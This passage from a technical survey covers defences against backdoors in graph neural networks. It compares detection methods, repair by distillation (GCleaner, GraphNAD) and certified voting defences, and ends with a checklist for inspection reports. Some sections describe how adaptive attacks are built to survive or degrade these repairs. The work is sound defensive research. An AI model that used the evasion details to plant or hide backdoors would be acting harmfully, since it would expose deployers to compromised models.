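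Zhao and colleagues add that RIGBD can't handle clean-label attacks because it relies on labels changing. Their study reports no results for RIGBD on the clean-label version of UGBA, so their claim is an inference from its design. A defender considering RIGBD or another defence should first plant known triggers in a trusted copy of the graph and check how many the defence finds.

### Classifying models by their weights

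A detector trained on a collection of clean and backdoored models can classify a finished model from its weights. Inspecting the model requires no training graphs, although building the collection does.

The order of the weights causes a difficulty. Suppose a small network computes

$$3\max(0, 2x) + \max(0, 5x).$$

For example, a network's two hidden units might have incoming weights of 2 and 5 and outgoing weights of 3 and 1. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (2, 5, 3, 1) to (5, 2, 1, 3) without changing any prediction. A layer with 64 hidden units has about $10^{89}$ possible orders, so a detector that reads a plain list of weights could treat a reordering as a real difference between models.

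A graph metanetwork turns the inspected model into a graph, with units as nodes and weights as edges, and applies a GNN to it. Neighbourhood aggregation doesn't depend on the order of the nodes, so the detector's output stays the same when hidden units swap places.

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* applies this approach to ResNets, a common family of image classifiers. Its results are near-perfect but cover only a familiar architecture and familiar attacks. None of the inspected models are GNNs, although the detector itself is one.

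Nobody appears to have published a suitable collection of clean and backdoored GNNs. Computing power is probably not the main obstacle for small models, since Downer and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. Large pre-trained networks, such as the ChEMBL model in the toxicity experiment, would need much more computing power.

A useful collection would need to include adaptive triggers and some attacks that the detector wasn't trained on. Otherwise, the detector could score well just by memorising known attacks. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 5% would take another 59 clean models, even if the detector flagged none of them.

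Like reference models, the collection should match the suspected model's architecture and task. If a detector trained on molecule classifiers is used to inspect a malware classifier, it might respond to the difference between molecules and call graphs rather than to a backdoor. Building a separate collection for every task would avoid this, but an inspector with enough data and time to do so might prefer to train a replacement model.

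### Access, coverage and known failures

| Method | What it judges | What the inspector needs | Triggers tested | Known failures or gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBD | Training graphs or nodes | Labelled training data and a model trained on it | Random, clean-label and several optimised triggers | Most node-classification attacks tested; weak on Motif-Backdoor |
| Seven combined metrics | Training graphs | The same, plus clean graphs | Six attacks, including one designed against the method | Many false alarms when poisoning is rare; GTA untested |
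| RIGBD | Training nodes | The poisoned graph and its labels | Subgraph triggers and SPEAR | Feature-based triggers; conflicting results on subgraphs |
| CoGBD | Training nodes | The poisoned graph and its labels | GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR | Flags a fixed percentage even in clean data |
| PRAETORIAN | Training nodes | The poisoned graph and its labels | Four subgraph attacks and five adaptive attacks | One-node clean-label triggers |
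| DShield | Labelled training nodes | The poisoned graph and its labels | Ten dirty-label, two clean-label and five adaptive attacks | Some triggers on PubMed and OGB-arxiv |
| MAD | Training nodes and edges | The poisoned graph and its labels | GTA, DPGBA and two versions of UGBA | Removes a fixed percentage; no adaptive test |
| Weight-based classifiers | Finished models | The weights and a detector trained on similar models | Backdoors in image classifiers | No demonstration on GNNs; unfamiliar attacks and architectures |

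If a GNN is delivered without its training data, only the weight-based approach is designed to determine directly whether the model is backdoored, and it still needs a suitable collection of GNNs. The seven metrics could provide indirect evidence if the inspector has clean graphs and a sample of suspicious inputs. If several flagged inputs share the same unusual subgraph, that would be a reason to inspect the model more closely, but neither XGBD nor the metrics can find a trigger that isn't in any of the inputs.

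Even with the supplier's training graph, an inspector may not be able to tell whether the model is backdoored. If the supplier trained on clean data and altered the weights afterwards, RIGBD, CoGBD, PRAETORIAN, DShield and MAD would have no poison to find. To benefit from these defences, the inspector would have to deploy a retrained model instead of the delivered one.

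## Acting on an uncertain verdict: repair and certified limits

Some inspections give reason to suspect a backdoor but no way to confirm it or rule it out. The buyer can then reject the model, repair it, train a replacement, or deploy the original behind a defence that works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Rejecting or replacing the model

Rejection makes sense when a replacement is cheap. Let $q$ be the probability, after the inspection, that the model is backdoored, $C$ the cost of replacing it, and $L$ the damage from a successful attack. If an attacker would certainly use the backdoor and the replacement would be clean, replacing the model costs less on average than keeping it when $qL > C$. In the earlier example, where 15% of alarms were correct, the damage from an attack would have to exceed about 6.7 times the replacement cost to justify replacing a flagged model. For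 a model that passed, $q$ was about 0.1%, so the damage would have to exceed roughly 1,000 times the replacement cost.

Training a new model from scratch removes a backdoor planted in the old weights. But if the training data is poisoned, the new model will learn the same backdoor, so the owner needs a defence that finds and neutralises poisoned nodes or graphs. Large pre-trained networks are also expensive to replace.

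Fine-tuning the suspected model on clean data takes fewer resources but often leaves the backdoor in place. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested this against the GTA attack in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, using PROTEINS, a dataset of 1,113 protein graphs. The attack originally succeeded 94% of the time on average. After fine-tuning on 5% of the data, it succeeded between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on the GNN architecture. With 20%, the range was 23% to 63%.

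### Unlearning a recovered trigger

GCleaner reconstructs a trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. It takes two copies of the suspected model, fine-tunes one on clean graphs and freezes it as the "teacher", then repairs the other, the "student". The method is a form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another.

Let $G$ be a clean graph and $G'$ the same graph with the recovered trigger. Write $F_S$ and $F_T$ for the class scores that the student and teacher produce before converting them to probabilities. The core of the training objective is

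$$\lVert F_S(G') - F_S(G)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert F_S(G) - F_T(G)\rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is small when the trigger barely changes the student's scores. The second keeps the student's scores close to the teacher's on clean graphs. Suppose the student's scores on a clean graph are (4, 1) and the teacher's are (3.8, 1.2), and adding the trigger changes the student's to (0, 6). The first term is then 16 + 25 = 41 and the second is 0.08, so training mostly changes how the student responds to the trigger.

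The second term is necessary because a model could make the first term zero by giving every graph the same scores. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 small graphs. Using only the first term cut accuracy from 97.1% to 79.1%, no better than always choosing the larger class, which makes up 80% of the data. Adding the second term raised accuracy to 92.4%. The full method also compares heat maps of the nodes that matter at each layer, with and without the trigger. Adding this comparison raised accuracy to 95.4% and lowered the ASR from 13.0% to 6.6%.

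With clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset, GCleaner reduced the ASR to below 7% for all four attacks on all four datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 2.7 percentage points. With 1%, which is only about 12 graphs for the Bitcoin dataset, the ASR was still below 10%. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues repaired the AIDS models using graphs from unrelated datasets, the ASR was 9% to 13%, but accuracy fell to between 88% and 93%.

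### Whether the repair needs the right trigger

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared triggers placed at random with triggers placed on the least important nodes. The table adds repair results to this comparison. It gives the success rate of each recovered trigger before the repair and the success rate of the attack afterwards.

| Attack | Random placement: recovered trigger | Random placement: attack after repair | Least important nodes: recovered trigger | Least important nodes: attack after repair |
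|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 95.8% | 15.3% | 98.4% | 6.6% |
| GTA | 100.0% | 17.5% | 100.0% | 2.0% |
| Explainability-based | 88.6% | 19.1% | 97.7% | 6.8% |
| Motif-Backdoor | 82.2% | 30.8% | 79.7% | 4.1% |

Repairing a model with even a poorly recovered trigger removes much of the backdoor, but a trigger's high success rate doesn't mean it will be good for repair. Both triggers for GTA worked every time, yet repair with one left an ASR almost nine times as high as repair with the other. For Motif-Backdoor, the slightly weaker trigger led to a far better repair.

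The repair also depends on the number of nodes in the recovered trigger. With a single node, the random-subgraph attack still succeeded 23.1% of the time after repair. Larger triggers captured more of the backdoor but also removed more of the model's ordinary knowledge, and accuracy dropped to 80.6% at the largest size tested. An inspector who doesn't know the attacker's trigger size has to balance these risks without knowing the ASR.

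An attacker can also try to defeat the recovery step by training the backdoored model to give dissimilar outputs for different triggered graphs. In tests on the AIDS dataset, models trained this way could not keep both attack success rate and clean accuracy high. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GCleaner would recover only an adversarial change from such a model and couldn't remove the backdoor completely.

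### Repair without a trigger

GraphNAD, the method that Zhang, Rao and colleagues propose, doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all. It also uses a fine-tuned teacher and the original model as the student, but it compares how much attention each layer gives to every node. For node $v$, the attention is

$$A(v) = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)} \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i(v)|^2,$$

where $F_i(v)$ is the $i$-th of the $C$ numbers in the node's vector at that layer, and $\deg(v)$ is its number of edges. In methanol, the carbon has four bonds and each hydrogen has one, so if their vectors were the same length, the carbon would get four times the attention. GraphNAD scales each layer's attention values to a common length and trains the student to match the teacher's. It also matches how the node vectors change from one layer to the next, and includes the usual classification loss to preserve accuracy.

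With 3% clean data, the ASR was at most 3.5% for three attacks on four datasets. Accuracy usually changed little, but fell by up to 5.7 percentage points on COLLAB. Fine-tuning alone left far more of the backdoor in place, so the student can end up much cleaner than its teacher. Zhang, Rao and colleagues attribute this to the attention values, which exaggerate small differences between the two models. It is still surprising that copying a partly cleaned model works so well, so inspectors should test the method on their own architecture. It may work less well on networks with fewer than three layers.

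Zhang, Rao and colleagues varied the size of the planted triggers from 5% to 50% of the graph, and GraphNAD reduced the attack success rate to about zero throughout. Pruning and randomised smoothing, two older defences, got worse as triggers grew. GraphNAD therefore has an advantage when an inspector suspects a trigger too large for the search.

An attacker who knows about GraphNAD can make the repair greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Zhang, Rao and colleagues trained GTA to keep the backdoored model's attention close to a clean model's. GraphNAD still cut the ASR to below 8%, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.8% on PROTEINS and from 78.2% to 66.0% on COLLAB. Always choosing the larger class on PROTEINS would be right about 60% of the time, so the repaired model had lost most of its advantage over that baseline.

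### Repairing a benign model by mistake

The experiments on both methods start from models with a known backdoor, so they don't measure the harm that repair does to a benign model. This matters because most flagged models are benign when backdoors are rare.

GCleaner's risk to a clean model is more obvious than GraphNAD's. In a toxicity model with no backdoor, its search might return a real sign of toxicity, such as a nitro group, and the repair would then train the model to make the same prediction with or without that group. If few test molecules contain a nitro group, overall accuracy might barely change even though the model had become worse at predicting their toxicity. GraphNAD doesn't target any particular pattern, so its main risk is probably overfitting to a handful of clean graphs.

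Before deploying a repaired model, the inspector should compare its per-class accuracy with the original model's on clean graphs that the repair didn't use. Graphs that naturally contain the recovered pattern are also worth checking.

Checking that a repair has removed the backdoor is hard because the inspector doesn't have the attacker's trigger. Retesting the recovered trigger provides little evidence, since the repair trained the model to ignore it. A better test is to plant known triggers in another copy of the model, apply the same repair, and check whether those triggers still work. Even if they don't, the attacker's backdoor could remain if it was designed to survive repair.

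### Voting over pieces of a graph

The remaining choice is to leave the model unchanged and give it only pieces of each incoming graph. *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) does this without clean data or access to the weights. An earlier version, *Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), describes the intended customer as a company that hires an outside firm to protect a model without revealing how the model works.

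GraphProt first removes nodes that look out of place. It splits the nodes into two groups by their connections and again by their features, then drops those that fall into the smaller group both times. It samples five subgraphs from the remaining nodes, runs the model on each, and takes the majority answer. The simplest sampling method picks 20% of the nodes at random. Another divides the graph into clusters and takes one node from each, so every subgraph includes nodes from across the graph.

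The cluster version reduced GTA's average ASR on a standard GNN across six datasets from 94.2% to 15.0%. The same triggers succeeded 15.6% of the time on benign models, so the defence removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. Accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below that of an undefended benign model. A benign model behind the same defence would probably lose a similar amount.

The subgraphs are often very small. An average AIDS graph has about 16 nodes, so a subgraph with 20% of them has three. If five of the 16 belong to a trigger, about 70% of random three-node samples contain at least one trigger node, but only 2% consist entirely of trigger nodes. GraphProt therefore works mostly because fragments of a trigger fail to activate the backdoor. The ASR rose sharply when triggers had about eight nodes, half the average AIDS graph. An attacker who trained the backdoor to respond to fragments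 might do better against small subgraphs.

Smaller samples lower the ASR but also leave less evidence for the correct class. When Xi and colleagues tested randomised smoothing, stronger subsampling weakened their attack but also lowered clean accuracy. GraphProt's accuracy and ASR both rose as the samples grew. In the tests by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, randomised smoothing lowered accuracy by up to 12 points and still left an ASR of 24% to 80%.

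### From a vote to a guarantee

Some voting methods come with a certificate, a proof that no trigger below a certain size can change the answer. The certificate holds whether the trigger is shared or adaptive and whether the model is benign or backdoored, but the certified answer can still be wrong.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues developed one, randomised subsampling, in their original paper on graph backdoors. It treats a graph with $n$ nodes as a list of $s = n(n-1)/2$ node pairs, each connected or not. It keeps $z$ random pairs, deletes all other edges, and uses the GNN to classify the resulting graph. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

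Suppose the winning class gets a share $p$ of the votes, and a trigger changes $R$ pairs. A random sample misses all of them with probability

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}.$$

The trigger can affect at most a share $1-q$ of the samples, so the winning class, which starts with a share of $p$, keeps at least $p - (1-q)$. It still has a majority if $q > 1.5 - p$. In practice, the defender estimates $p$ from a limited number of samples and uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

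This condition is very hard to meet for large triggers. On Twitter, the default trigger can change up to 78 of the 1,953 node pairs in an average graph. Even if every vote agrees, $q$ must exceed one half, which means keeping at most 16 pairs. About half of those would be connected, so the GNN would have to classify a 63-node graph from about eight edges.

In the experiments, every certified size on Twitter was less than 10% of the average node count, or six nodes at most. The defence did better in practice than the certificates guaranteed. It reduced the ASR by 39 percentage points against triggers of 20%, while reducing accuracy by two points, but it reduced the ASR by less than one point against triggers of 30%.

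Those results also required training the GNN on subsampled graphs. Without that training, the defended model's accuracy on Twitter was 43%, and the ASR was 97%. A buyer with a finished model would therefore have to retrain it to use this defence. GraphProt works without retraining, possibly because it keeps the edges between the nodes it samples, so its subgraphs look more like ordinary graphs.

The random-sampling version of GraphProt has a certificate that counts changed nodes, so it covers changes to features as well as edges. If a trigger changes $r$ of $n$ nodes, a sample of $m$ nodes drawn with replacement contains none of them with probability $(1-r/n)^m$. For a 16-node graph and samples of three, this is 0.54 when $r$ is 3 and 0.42 when it is 4. Even a unanimous vote guarantees the answer only if this probability exceeds one half, so the certificate here covers at most three changed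 nodes.

Using 1,000 subgraphs per graph, *GraphProt* reports a certified accuracy of 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, another molecular dataset. Accuracy on graphs with triggers was higher, at 56.4% and 40.3%. These results are poor; on AIDS, a program that always chose the larger class would be right about 80% of the time, and no trigger could change its answer. The theorem also describes sampling from the original graph, but the method filters the graph first. Because the filter examines the whole graph, a trigger could affect which ordinary nodes it removes, and the guarantee would have to account for that.

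### Dividing the graph into separate parts

The arithmetic is simpler if the parts don't overlap. Suppose a defender divides a graph into 30 parts, keeps only the edges inside each part, and runs the model on each part to classify it. Class A gets 22 votes and class B gets 8, a margin of 14.

A trigger that touches one part can switch at most one vote. If that vote moves from A to B, the margin shrinks by two. Six parts can therefore reduce it by at most 12, leaving A ahead by 16 votes to 14. With seven parts, the vote could be tied at 15. In general, a trigger that touches $k$ parts can't change the winner if

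$$2k < N_A - N_B,$$

where $N_A$ is the number of votes for the winner and $N_B$ the number for the runner-up.

The same reasoning works backwards when an incoming graph may already carry a trigger. If the defender sees 22 votes to 8 and an attacker has altered at most six parts, class A must also have won on the original graph.

The proof holds only if the rule that assigns nodes to parts doesn't depend on edges or features the attacker can change. In a call graph, the defender could assign each function by a hash of its name, but renaming a function would then affect both its old part and its new one. Features such as degree also have to be recalculated within each part, because otherwise one new edge between two parts would affect both.

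Six altered nodes with unchanged names touch at most six parts, so no such trigger can overturn the 22-to-8 vote. Even a unanimous vote among 30 parts is guaranteed to hold against only 14 nodes, fewer than the 24 that BadImplant adds to a CIFAR-10 graph by default.

The method suits large graphs much better than molecules. A molecule with 19 atoms can't fill 30 parts, while an average Android call graph would have about 191 nodes in each part. But if the assignment is effectively random, only about one edge in 30 joins nodes in the same part, so about 840 of the call graph's 25,235 edges would remain across all the parts. The model would probably need training on such parts to classify them well.

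### Certified size and measured size

The certificate gives a limit on how much an attacker may change an incoming graph. The MPC is an estimate, computed from the model itself, of the smallest change that is enough to reach a class. An unusually small MPC is a reason to suspect the model, while a large certified size is good for the defender.

If a search finds a three-node trigger, a defence certified for three nodes may still fail, because the attacker may have planted a larger one. The MPC and the certificate also use different units. With the encoding used for methanol, an MPC of 6 could mean three changed atom types or three new bonds, while a certificate might count nodes, node pairs or parts.

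The inspector can still check a certified defence by running the search against the complete voting system. If the search finds a trigger that touches only six parts and overturns a vote of 22 to 8, the implementation must contain a mistake.

### What an inspection report should state

1. The exact model file, its architecture and supplier, and whether the inspector had the training data.
2. The source and number of clean graphs in each class, and how many the model already misclassified.
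3. The triggers that the search covered: changes to edges, features or both, added nodes, shared or adaptive patterns, the maximum number of nodes, and any rules that keep the graph realistic.
4. The definition of cost, including the weight of an edge, the scaling of features, and whether the inspector fixed these before seeing any results.
5. The required success rate, the number of restarts and placements, and how well the same search recovered known triggers that the inspector planted in a copy.
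6. The distribution of costs for every class, alongside the same measurements from benign models, with the number of those models and how closely they match the inspected one.
7. The decision rule, its false-alarm and detection rates, the number of models behind each rate, and the assumed share of backdoored models.
8. Any recovered pattern, how often it occurs naturally, and what a specialist in the field made of it.
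9. The verdict and its scope, such as "no shared trigger of up to six nodes found", with "inconclusive" available as a result.
10. For a repaired model, the success rates of known planted triggers before and after the same repair, and the change in clean accuracy for each class.
11. For a model behind a voting defence, the certified size and its unit, the share of graphs that are both correct and certified, and the accuracy lost on clean graphs.
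12. The changes that would require a new inspection, such as further fine-tuning or a new version from the supplier.
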